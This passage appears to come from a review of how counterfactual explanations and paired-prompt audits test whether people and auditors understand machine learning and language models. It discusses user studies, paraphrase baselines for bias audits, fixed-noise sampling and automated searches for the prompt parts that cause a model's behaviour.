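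The participants did three tasks. When they estimated the true price while seeing the model's estimate, only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. When they predicted the model's estimate without seeing it, no group did significantly better than another. When they could choose between answering themselves and leaving it to the model, the interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations, but only if they could see all the features.

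Röber and colleagues describe the first result as better "model understanding", but people could have got it just by moving their estimates toward the model's, which were usually better than their own. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier experiments that scored people and models jointly, because explanations may have changed how much people relied on the model without improving their understanding of it. The results also don't establish that intervals are better than single counterfactuals, since the difference between those two groups was not significant.

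### Closest or realistic counterfactuals

Counterfactuals had a much larger effect in a computer game described in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022). Players feed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model determines how the pack grows or shrinks. The game lasts 12 rounds. After every second round, players review their choices, and some also see counterfactuals, which are similar meals that would have worked better.

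In the harder of two experiments, growth depended on three of the plants. All 19 players without counterfactuals ended with the minimum of two aliens, while the packs of the 20 players with counterfactuals grew on average. In the easier experiment, growth depended on two plants. Both groups improved, but the 22 players with counterfactuals did better than the 21 without.

These scores partly measure how useful the advice was, because a player could copy the suggested meal without understanding why it worked. So the researchers also asked players which plants mattered. In the harder experiment, players with counterfactuals judged 3.0 of the five plants correctly on average, compared with 1.9 for the others. In the easier one, the averages were 3.2 and 3.0, which is not a reliable difference, but all the players with counterfactuals recognised that the main plant mattered, compared with 57%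 of the others. The players with counterfactuals had learned something about the model, though less than their scores suggest.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, used the same game to compare closest and realistic counterfactuals. They recruited 100 people and analysed the 74 who passed their checks on attention and effort. Forty of them saw the closest counterfactual, and 34 saw a realistic one, restricted to meals in the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the realistic counterfactuals to teach more, but the players who saw the closest ones ended with larger packs. The difference was significant only in the last two rounds.

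The two groups found the feedback about equally useful, rating it 3.7 and 3.6 out of 5. They did not differ reliably in identifying the plants that mattered to the model, even though one group had fed the aliens better. Only the group with realistic counterfactuals beat chance, averaging 3.2 correct out of five where guessing would give 2.5. The group with the closest counterfactuals averaged 2.9.

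Kuhl and colleagues suggest that small edits seem more natural to people and are easier to compare with the original. Their result is a reason to keep edits small for readers who don't know what a normal input looks like. It provides little evidence about the benefits of realism, because the training data came from a set in which every combination of leaves was equally common. A meal outside the training data was therefore no stranger than one inside it, and no meal was as absurd as a GPA of 8.4. A loan officer who knows what ordinary applications look like might learn more from realistic edits, but this experiment could not test that.

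### Measured and felt understanding

Many studies ask readers whether they understand but do not test whether they do. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many such questions, including whether people agree that an explanation helps them "completely understand" a prediction. One of the few measures of actual understanding it lists compares the features people think are important with those the model uses.

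Recent work on counterfactuals also relies heavily on ratings. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated counterfactuals on overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, including trust and understandability. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) collected similar ratings of 85 counterfactuals. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 20 people preferred the closest counterfactual in only 64% of cases. Preferences matter for recourse, but they are not evidence that anybody learned how the model behaves.

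*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a loan experiment in which people who saw counterfactuals reported understanding the AI's information less well than people who saw that information without any explanation.

Experiments with experts have also mostly collected ratings. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five invented patients for whom a neural network predicted a high risk of death or transfer to intensive care. Each clinician saw three types of explanation for every patient and rated, from −2 to 2, whether each one had improved their understanding of the model. The average rating was 0.74 for explanations that scored the importance of each measurement, 0.55 for counterfactuals and 0.52 for if-then rules. Brown and colleagues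 acknowledge that such ratings may not match objective measures, and they did not ask the clinicians to predict the model's output for other patients.

A study of 118 people without medical expertise found a different ranking. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* considers it the most rigorous study in its review. Counterfactual images did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction than two methods that highlight parts of the image. The two studies differ in their readers, data and way of presenting the explanations, so they don't establish which type of explanation is best for experts.

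### Mistaking the model for the world

A reader can understand a counterfactual correctly as a statement about the model and still draw a false conclusion about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group read that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A second group also read a counterfactual for each of nine factors, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. A third group read nothing about an AI system.

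Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with each factor to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary. Those who read the counterfactuals gave stronger recommendations than either of the other groups, but their expectations were no higher than those of people who had read only the prediction. For example, they were more willing to suggest that Tom buy an office plant, but did not consider one a better sign of a high salary. The effect did not appear for an advanced degree or the choice between public and private employment, which people already believed could affect pay.

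A second experiment, with 271 people, replicated the effect and tested a warning. Some participants read that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. The warning reduced the recommendations of people who read counterfactuals to about the level of those who read only the prediction. Tešić and Hahn gave the warning its own page and repeated it before the questions, so a less prominent warning might have less effect. Auditors may need the same warning, because an auditor who mistook a correlation for a cause could excuse a lender for using a feature, believing that the feature causes people to repay.

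### Readers who can run their own tests

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who spent between eight minutes and half an hour on the task. The models they had to predict used five to ten features. None was a language model, and researchers have separately tested language models' explanations of their own answers. Participants usually saw one counterfactual per case, chosen by the researchers. An expert overseer can test more. After reading that John would have been under the limit with three units of alcohol instead of four, the overseer can try two units, a heavier John or an empty stomach. The experiments don't show how much a trained person learns from a series of tests like that.

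The alien game comes closest, because players chose their own inputs and saw the results. In its harder version, changing the amount of the main plant had an effect only if the amounts of two others were in the right range, as they are in about 12% of possible meals. Unsurprisingly, players without counterfactuals failed to work this out in 12 rounds. The counterfactual search helped by directing players to meals that worked. An overseer with a computer could try all 16,807 possible meals and recover the rule completely. The players' failure is therefore evidence only about what people can learn from a dozen queries.

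Overseers can also apply the prediction test to themselves. Before running each new edited input, they can write down what they expect the model to do, then count how often they were right. Someone who predicted as poorly as the readers of the reversed alcohol app would get only about seven out of 16 right, which would give them a reason to doubt their understanding of the model, however confident they felt.

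## Audits of language models with paired prompts

To find out whether a language model treats men and women differently, an auditor can send it two prompts that differ only in the person's gender and compare the answers. The auditor repeats the swap over many prompts and usually reports the flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which the answer changes. Each prompt serves as its own control, so in a medical audit, for example, it doesn't matter that male and female patients tend to have different illnesses. Automated searches look for causes that nobody has suspected. Investigators of AI agents use the paired design but edit the agent's surroundings.

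When the lender that scored income and years employed changed its decision after a change of birthplace, this proved that birthplace mattered. A changed answer from a language model is weaker evidence. An application form has one box for birthplace, but a text can express a factor in many ways, and the model may react to the choice of words instead of the factor. When answers are sampled randomly, they may also differ by chance.

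### One factor, many wordings

A patient asking for medical advice online might describe herself as "28F". To change her gender, an auditor could write "28M", add "I am a man", or give her a male first name. Each edit changes the wording differently, and the model may not respond to all of them alike.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in terms of causal inference. A treatment that comes in several versions has a single well-defined effect only if every version has the same effect. A trial of "exercise" in which some participants swam and others lifted weights might therefore not measure a single effect. Every edit to a text is a compound treatment because it combines the factor with the words that express it. As when a name is changed on a CV, a different answer shows only that some part of the edit mattered.

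Some researchers propose comparing the effect of an edit, such as a gender swap, with a paraphrase baseline, which is the change in output caused by rewording that keeps the meaning. If such rewording changes the answers as often as a gender swap does, the auditor has no evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

They first tried this on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, after removing those for which gender was clinically relevant. For each question they swapped all the gendered words, and separately had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one sentence. They tested two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

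| Model | Flip rate, gender swap | Flip rate, paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the gender swap. For the smaller model, a rough calculation gives the same message. If the two flip rates are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is

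$$\sqrt{\frac{0.149\times 0.851+0.141\times 0.859}{919}}\approx 0.0164$$

The gap is 0.008, or about half a standard error, which chance could easily produce. (The two rates come from the same questions, so they are not really independent. Yang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole questions, and their p-value corresponds to about 0.6 standard errors.)

Someone who saw only the 14.9% would probably conclude that the model's diagnoses depended on gender to a worrying extent. But the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of gender itself. On the same rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −2.4 to 4.0 percentage points. An auditor would need about 15,500 questions for a gap of 0.8 points to equal two standard errors.

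The larger model gave a different result, which the paper's abstract leaves out. The gender swap flipped about 13 more answers than the paraphrase did, and a finer measure of change also favoured a gender effect, with a p-value of 0.016. Neither result would be statistically significant after correction for the four tests in this experiment, so they are weak evidence of some sensitivity to gender beyond wording.

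### Matching the size of the edit

A gender swap that changes one word should be compared with a paraphrase that changes about as little, because larger paraphrases can flip a model's answer more often. Yang and colleagues showed this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. As paraphrases went from changing 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to changing 60%, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another.

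They therefore match each paraphrase to the edit it is compared with. They count the tokens that the edit inserts, deletes or replaces, divide by the length of the original, and ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes about the same share. The program measures the result and repeats the request, up to 50 times, until the two shares are within half a percentage point of each other. If no attempt comes that close, it generally keeps the closest one that doesn't exceed the target. In one 58-token message, the gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

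*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) put three yes-or-no questions to four language models and 36 medical students: whether a patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a resource such as a test or a referral. A small language model edited the patients' texts by swapping the gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases such as "kind of", or adding colourful ones such as "wow". The paper concluded that gender and style influenced the models more than they influenced the clinicians, but it had no paraphrase baseline. A later study re-examined the audit using matched paraphrases.

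They measured stability with mutual information, which also makes the comparison with clinicians unreliable. Mutual information is how much knowing the answer to the original text reduces uncertainty about the answer to the edited text, so it can't be high if nearly all the answers are the same. A model that recommends a test for 99 of 100 patients, and for the same 99 after the edit, is perfectly stable but scores only 0.06. A clinician who recommends the test for half the patients and changes 20 of the 100 answers, ten in each direction, scores 0.19. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a resource, so they could have scored below the clinicians without changing more answers.

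Yang and colleagues repeated the gender and style tests on 100 of the original texts, using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, five measures of change and two models, with a significance threshold of about 0.004 to allow for the number of tests. Only five results were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model, so the gender edits had no significant effect on either model.

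The five results measure only two effects, one on managing at home and one on coming in, so they amount to less than they seem to. The effect on managing at home is large. The share of answers that flipped was 17 percentage points higher with colourful language than with the paraphrases. Some of that difference may be due to the size of the edits, since many of the colourful rewrites were so long that GPT-5.2 could not produce a paraphrase to match.

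With so few texts, failing to pass the threshold is also weak evidence of no effect. If both flip rates were near 10% and independent, the gap between them would have to be at least about 11 percentage points to pass. The re-analysis undermines the claim that these two models are especially sensitive to gender, but it could have missed a moderate effect on flips. It also did not cover GPT-4 or the medical model in the original audit.

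### Changes too small to flip an answer

Flip rates miss any change that leaves the preferred answer in place. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the model's preferred answer is still "yes", and the flip rate records nothing. An auditor who can see the probabilities can measure the change for each prompt directly. One such measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD:

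$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of each possible answer $k$ before and after the edit, and $M$ is their average. The JSD is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two prompts never produce the same answer. The fall from 95% to 85% has a JSD of 0.021. A fall from 55% to 45% has a JSD of only 0.007 but flips the preferred answer, so a flip rate would count this smaller change but not the larger one.

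In simulations where Yang and colleagues set the true effect, the JSD detected moderate effects that flip rates and mutual information almost always missed. When there was no effect, their tests gave false positives in 4.3% of cases on average, close to the intended 5%.

They also ran two checks with real prompts. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped for 87% of texts with the smaller Llama model and 96% with the larger, far more than with paraphrases. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046). The positive control shows only that the method can detect a very large effect, so the simulations are better evidence that it can detect a moderate one.

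A test on short biographies of professors and nurses did find a small gender effect. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in 4,472 biographies and asked two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to name the person's profession. Since they expected a female version to make "professor" less likely, they could test for a shift in that direction:

$$\Delta_i=\beta\,d_i+\varepsilon_i$$

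For biography $i$, $\Delta_i$ is the log-odds of "professor" for the gender-swapped version minus the log-odds for the paraphrased version. The variable $d_i$ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. Random shifts caused by wording occur in both directions and largely cancel out, so $\beta$ estimates the consistent effect of gender.

The shift in log-odds, $\beta$, was −0.52 for the smaller model and −0.49 for the larger, and chance could not plausibly explain either. A fall of 0.5 in log-odds would lower a probability from 50% to 38%. But the models were nearly certain about most biographies, with log-odds that typically varied by 15 to 20, so the shift rarely changed the answer. The gender swap flipped answers only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the effect on Qwen3-8B's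 flip rate was no longer significant, while $\beta$ hardly changed.

### Shifts that cancel and shifts that add up

The direction of a change matters just as much in DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions such as whether to approve a request. Its creators had reported demographic effects in Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues ran 70 of its scenarios on the two Llama models, comparing a white, 60-year-old man with 14 variants that each differed in gender, race or age. On the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a favourable answer by 1.00 on average, and making the person 100 years old lowered it by 0.72. But none of the 14 changes had an effect significantly different from that of matched paraphrases on either model.

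They conclude that the models' response to demographics is statistically indistinguishable from their response to paraphrases. That is true on the measures they used, but none of these shows whether an edit favours or harms the person. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 50% in all 70 scenarios. Changing the person's race raises it to 73% every time, while paraphrasing raises it to 73% in half the scenarios and lowers it to 27% in the other half. The JSD is the same for both edits in every scenario, so a test based on it finds no difference. But changing the race raises the average probability by 23 percentage points, and paraphrasing doesn't change it.

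Real scenarios would not be this neat, and the published results don't include the average direction of the paraphrases' effects, so readers can't check whether rewording also shifts the answers consistently one way. Without that comparison, the result shows that individual decisions moved about as much under rewording as under a change of group, but not whether the models favour some groups on average. Yang and colleagues decided that their directional test applied less directly here than to the biographies, because each contrast here compares one group with a fixed reference person.

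Yang and colleagues' replication of a study of pain treatment has a similar weakness. GPT-2 Large, an old model, gave significantly different probabilities of refusing treatment in five of 28 comparisons between groups defined by race and gender. In four of the five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect, which they take as a reason to doubt that race was the cause. But two significant effects can still differ in size or direction, so an auditor has to test the difference between them. Yang and colleagues did test this difference for race in a separate analysis of three models. They found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients relative to matched paraphrases, but they used only 50 patient descriptions.

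### When paraphrases are a poor control

Paraphrases can change the meaning of a prompt. One patient asked whether to worry about an ache after sneezing. In a long paraphrase published as an example, GPT-5.2 changed the question to whether to "be worried or consider this urgent". A model deciding whether the patient should come in might well respond to the added mention of urgency. Such changes inflate the baseline, which makes a real gender effect harder to detect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their tests conservative for this reason. The inflated baseline makes their positive results more convincing, but it also weakens their null results as evidence that gender has no effect.

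In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) study how much a quality such as positive sentiment affects the scores that reward models give a language model's responses during training. A language model that rewrites a response to change its sentiment may also make unintended changes, such as correcting typing errors. They therefore have the response rewritten a second time, back to the original sentiment, and compare the two rewrites instead of comparing the first rewrite with the original.

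Suppose positive sentiment adds 2 points to the score and typing errors subtract 1. A positive response with errors scores 5. The negative rewrite also corrects the errors, so it loses 2 points and gains 1, for a score of 4. Comparing it with the original makes the effect of sentiment look like only 1 point. The second rewrite is positive and free of errors, so it scores 6, and comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 2 points.

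The proof that this works on average assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to that of the sentiment. An auditor could try the same with prompts by swapping the gender twice. If the model's answer differs between the original and the twice-swapped version, the swapping has changed something besides gender. This would not separate the effect of gender from the effect of wording, because a word such as "female" would still introduce both. Trying several ways of expressing gender would help with that.

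A high baseline can also be the more important finding. The smaller DeepSeek model changed its answer to about 130 of 919 medical questions when one sentence was reworded. A hospital should not use such a model to suggest diagnoses, whether or not it is biased. A high baseline also doesn't help a patient whose recommendation changes with her gender. If the changes go equally in both directions, neither sex is worse off on average, but individual patients still get different advice for no good reason.

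The models tested here are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and in these experiments the larger model was usually steadier than the smaller one. The rates are therefore weak evidence about the strongest current models, which need their own baselines.

Sensitivity to a factor is not necessarily wrong. Someone guessing a stranger's profession might reasonably consider gender, because most nurses are women. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore separately evaluates prompts where demographic information is relevant to the answer. It reports that standard alignment training, such as reinforcement learning, improved responses overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. Training on matched pairs of prompts reduced those differences, and the models still adapted their responses when the information was relevant.

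### A triage audit without a neutral phrase

Researchers still publish audits that lack a neutral control. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to rate the urgency of 352 real cases of children in an emergency department, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least). Under the heading "Additional Patient Context", they added to each case one phrase about the child's background or the circumstances of the visit, and compared the rating with the same model's rating without the phrase. The prompt included an instruction to ignore non-clinical information.

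The share of ratings that changed ranged from 5.3% for a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained for triage to 41.2% for the medical model MedGemma-27B-IT. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B changed 16.0% of its ratings.

As precautions, Aljohani and colleagues turned off random sampling in the models, repeated each run five times, and left one unstable model out of the bias analysis. They also added clinical facts, such as an active seizure, as a positive control. Their trained model made the rating more urgent in all 352 cases, so it had not simply learned to ignore added text.

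But they did not add a neutral phrase or paraphrase the cases. Every edited prompt contains a new heading and phrase, so either could have caused a change in the rating. Their results for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B suggest that this happened often.

| Phrase added | Any change | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | 19.9% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| No insurance | 19.6% | 14.5% | 5.1% |
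| Stable housing | 18.8% | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 18.2% | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| English-speaking | 19.0% | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 25.9% | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| Arrived on a weekday in the daytime | 19.9% | 16.5% | 3.4% |

Mentioning stable housing changed the rating slightly more often than mentioning homelessness, and mentioning commercial insurance changed it slightly more often than mentioning a lack of insurance. The phrase about arriving on a weekday in the daytime, which was about as neutral as any in the audit, changed more ratings than four of the five phrases about race. The total share of changed ratings is therefore poor evidence of bias and a poor basis for ranking the models, since some may react more to any added text.

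The direction of the changes is much better evidence. The prompts mentioning stable housing and homelessness both add the same heading, so comparing them removes the heading's effect. The rating became less urgent in 18.2% of cases with stable housing and 2.6% with homelessness, a gap of about seven standard errors assuming the two rates are independent. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap, but the model very probably reacts to the housing information in the phrases. Contrary to what one might fear, homeless children received more urgent ratings than children with stable homes.

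Testing a neutral phrase under the same heading, such as a note that the record is complete, would have required one more run per case. It would have shown how many of the changes came from the heading and the extra text, and whether training for triage made the model less sensitive to a patient's background in particular or to non-clinical additions in general.

### Telling an edit from chance

If a model samples its answers, an auditor first has to establish that the edit changed anything. Suppose the auditor asks a yes-or-no question ten times with each of two prompts and gets nine yeses from the original and five from the edited version. If all 20 answers came from the same distribution, then given 14 yeses in total, the original would still get at least nine of them about 7% of the time. Ten samples per prompt are therefore not enough for a single pair, although they may be enough when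 many pairs are analyzed together.

Free-text answers are harder to compare, because two answers can have the same meaning in different words. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a test for this case. The auditor draws several responses to the original prompt and the same number to the edited one. An embedding model converts each response into a list of numbers, so that responses with similar meanings get similar lists. The test then compares how similar the responses to the original prompt are to one another with how similar they are to the responses to the edited prompt. If the edit had no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike.

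The effect size is the JSD between the two sets of responses. To get a p-value, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the responses, divides them into two equal groups, and recalculates the effect size. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles with an effect at least as large as the original one. This requires no new responses from the model and no access to its internals.

Rauba and colleagues tried the test on a medical question by telling models to play a role. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, but two of the other four roles did, a comedian and a reviewer for an AI conference. The results depended heavily on the embedding model. With one of the four they compared, no medical role had a significant effect, but with each of the other three, all four medical roles did. The test also did not detect any role in prompts of 800 tokens or more.

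A null result therefore means only that the test found no difference in meaning with that embedding model and that number of samples. A positive result may be unimportant, because few edits leave a model's probabilities exactly as they were, and with enough samples the test could detect almost any edit, including a harmless paraphrase. Rauba and colleagues partly address this problem in another experiment, on advice about heart disease. They compare the model's responses to control edits that should not change the advice, such as a new name for the patient, with its responses to target edits that should, such as a higher cholesterol reading.

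Yang and colleagues found that the effect of an edit is much easier to distinguish from sampling noise than from the effect of a paraphrase. They drew ten answers to each original and edited MedPerturb text and tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers by more than repeated sampling would explain. Only two of those 14 also differed significantly from paraphrases, though the two tests use different statistics, which may account for some of the drop. For the larger model, the gender swap had an effect beyond sampling noise on two of the three questions, but the effect did not differ significantly from that of paraphrasing. The model therefore responded to the edit, but the results don't show that it responded to gender more than it would to any small change of wording.

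### Replaying the noise or drawing a fresh answer

Auditors who control how a model samples can remove the noise instead of averaging over it. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, store the random numbers behind an answer and reuse them after the edit. At each step, a language model assigns a probability $D_t$ to every possible next token $t$. Their sampler adds random noise $U_t$, drawn from a standard bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total:

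$$\arg\max_t\ \bigl(\log D_t+U_t\bigr)$$

This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Suppose the model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, and the noise is 0.2 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". Adding the noise to the natural log of each probability gives totals of −0.31 and −0.42, so the answer is "yes". If an edit raises "yes" to 70%, the same noise gives −0.16 and −0.70, and the answer is still "yes". If an edit lowers "yes" to 50%, the totals are −0.49 and −0.19, and the answer becomes "no".

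With the noise fixed, an edit that makes "yes" more likely can never turn a "yes" into a "no". Chatzi and colleagues call the general form of this property counterfactual stability. With a fresh draw, the answer can still change to "no", because a model that outputs "yes" 70% of the time outputs "no" the other 30%. Whether the noise is fixed or redrawn therefore has a large effect on flip rates for a single yes-or-no answer.

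| Edit | Answers that differ, fresh draw | Answers that differ, same noise |
|---|---|---|
| No edit, "yes" stays at 60% | 48% | 0% |
| "Yes" rises from 60% to 70% | 46% | 10% |

With fresh draws, the flip rate is lower after the edit than without one, so it is a misleading measure of sensitivity. The average share of yes answers is reliable under both methods and rises by ten percentage points, but an auditor using fresh draws would need about five times as many pairs to estimate that rise with the same precision.

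Fixing the noise requires control over the sampler, which users of most commercial models lack. Reusing the random seed does not always work. If the auditor changes a word partway through an answer and restarts from there, the random numbers line up with the wrong tokens. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to draw noise values consistent with the model's answer when nobody stored the original noise.

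Beckers (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that an auditor only needs to run a different prompt, several times if necessary, to say what the model would have answered to it. On his account, randomness is part of the model, and the first answer carries no information about what a different prompt would have produced. This method works with any model that accepts queries.

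He also points out that fixing the noise favours answers close to the original. That is useful for comparing two models efficiently, but it makes counterfactual explanations harder to find.

The two approaches disagree about individual cases. Suppose a model recommends a scan in half of all draws, whichever gender the prompt gives, and in one draw it recommends the scan for a woman. One sampler might toss a coin and recommend the scan on heads for either gender. Another might recommend it on heads for a woman and on tails for a man. Both recommend the scan half the time, so they can't be distinguished by querying the model, however many times. Yet with the same coin toss, a man would have got the scan from the first sampler but not from the second. Beckers uses a similar example to show that a model's probabilities alone don't determine what would have happened with the noise held fixed.

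An auditor with only query access can estimate how likely a model is to recommend a scan for a patient described as a woman and for the same patient described as a man. They can also estimate how much that probability varies when they reword the prompt without changing the patient's gender. But they can't tell whether a particular woman would have got the scan if she had been described as a man.

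## Automated searches for the causes of a model's behaviour

An auditor who swaps a patient's gender in a prompt already suspects that gender matters. When a model makes an odd mistake or writes something offensive, though, the overseer often can't tell which part of a long prompt led to it. Researchers have built programs that look for that part, either by hiding pieces of the prompt in turn or by having a language model guess at causes and then testing each guess with edits. Such a program runs many tests and reports the ones that seem to find a cause, so some of its findings may be due to chance.

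### Hiding parts of a prompt

A loan decision has a fixed set of outcomes, but a language model writes a text that usually differs each time. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, address this by using a classifier to score each text for one characteristic, such as toxicity. They sample several texts per prompt and combine the scores, for example into an average or the share of toxic texts. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of parts of the prompt that, when hidden, move the combined score past a chosen threshold.

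In the simplest example, GPT-2 responded 100 times to the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", and the stories' average sentiment was negative. Removing the word "horrible" raised the average above zero, so that word is the explanation. Many of the new stories were still negative, though, and a search for a change that left hardly any negative stories would have produced a different explanation or none.

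The parts can be words, sentences or whole documents. The search replaces a part with underscores instead of deleting it, so that the input still shows that something was there. It first hides each part on its own and scores a new batch of texts for each. If hiding a part moves the score past the threshold, that part counts as an explanation. The search then tries combinations of the remaining parts, smaller ones first, and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found. In the experiments it stopped after five explanations or 60 seconds.

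Goethals and colleagues had two small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, write articles from news headlines, and a classifier judged each article's political leaning. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", each model wrote right-leaning articles in eight of ten attempts. A set of words counted as an explanation if hiding it reduced the number of right-leaning articles to below five. For LLaMA, hiding "RFK" reduced the number to three, as did hiding "after" and "accusation" together. For OLMo, hiding any one of "Trump", "Democrat", "accusation", "challenges" or "to" reduced it to zero or one.

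### Minimal sets and random outputs

Goethals and colleagues call a set of words minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. Both of LLaMA's explanations are minimal by this definition, although one is twice as long as the other. "After" and "accusation" qualify as a pair because hiding either word alone left at least five right-leaning articles.

When outputs are random, a finding that a pair of words is minimal describes only one batch of articles. Suppose hiding "accusation" alone left exactly five right-leaning articles out of ten. Another ten might easily include only four, and then the pair would no longer be minimal.

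Chance can also produce an explanation where there is no cause. In the toxicity tests, the search accepted hidden words as an explanation if fewer than five of the 100 texts sampled without them were toxic. One prompt, about the website Breitbart and the Confederate flag, has 17 words, and 6 of OLMo's 100 responses to it were toxic. If the true rate is 6% and hiding a word never changes it, a new batch would still contain fewer than five toxic texts about 28% of the time, so about five of the 17 words would pass as explanations.

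The five words that the search returned for this prompt brought the count to 0 or 1, which is much stronger evidence than the threshold requires. But Goethals and colleagues picked prompts with high counts, which are partly due to chance, so the true rate may have been below 6%. An overseer can check by rerunning the original prompt and each reported explanation on new batches.

The underscores themselves may have an effect. Hiding the word "to", which has no obvious connection to politics, cut OLMo's right-leaning articles from eight to one. Perhaps a gap anywhere in a headline makes OLMo write a different kind of text. The search has no equivalent of a paraphrase baseline to rule this out.

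Follow-up experiments suggest that the words matter beyond the headlines in which the search found them. Goethals and colleagues listed the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines, then selected 100 new headlines containing many of them. OLMo's articles were right-leaning 49.8% of the time for these headlines and 38.3% of the time for random ones. Replacing the listed words with synonyms lowered the first figure to 31.4%, although a fair comparison would also have replaced other words in the same headlines.

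A test on story prompts did include that comparison. Rewording the sentences named in the explanations lowered average negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28, but rewording randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the improvement seems to have come from rewording itself. In 31.6% of cases the randomly chosen sentence was also in the explanation, which narrows the gap a little. The evidence that explanations help people find toxic prompts is weaker still. New prompts built from words in the explanations gave toxic output 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from any words in the most toxic prompts. With 100 prompts of each kind and the reported spread, that difference is about a third of a standard error.

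### Proposing shortcuts in text classifiers

A language model can propose causes that hiding words can't reveal, such as the length of a sentence or its similarity to another sentence, and a program can then test them.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text classifiers. One of its tasks uses MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are more common in contradicting sentences, so a classifier could score well by looking for negation without comparing the sentences.

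To find such shortcuts, UNMASK gives GPT-4o small batches of unlabelled examples and prompts it to identify recurring surface patterns. For each pattern, GPT-4o also writes a one-line program that returns true or false for any example. One program checks whether an example's two sentences share more than two words. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and UNMASK removed duplicates and faulty programs, leaving 172. It then used a statistical test to find patterns associated with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. UNMASK kept the ten that scored best on a mix of strength, frequency and precision.

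A pattern in the data may play no part in a trained classifier's decisions. UNMASK therefore checks whether the classifier chooses the label associated with the pattern more often when the pattern is present, using examples where that label is wrong. For patterns that pass this check, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The one-line program confirms that the pattern is gone. Another model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new sentence pair without being told the intended answer, and GPT-4o tries again if the label has changed. UNMASK confirms a shortcut if the rewriting lowers the classifier's average probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

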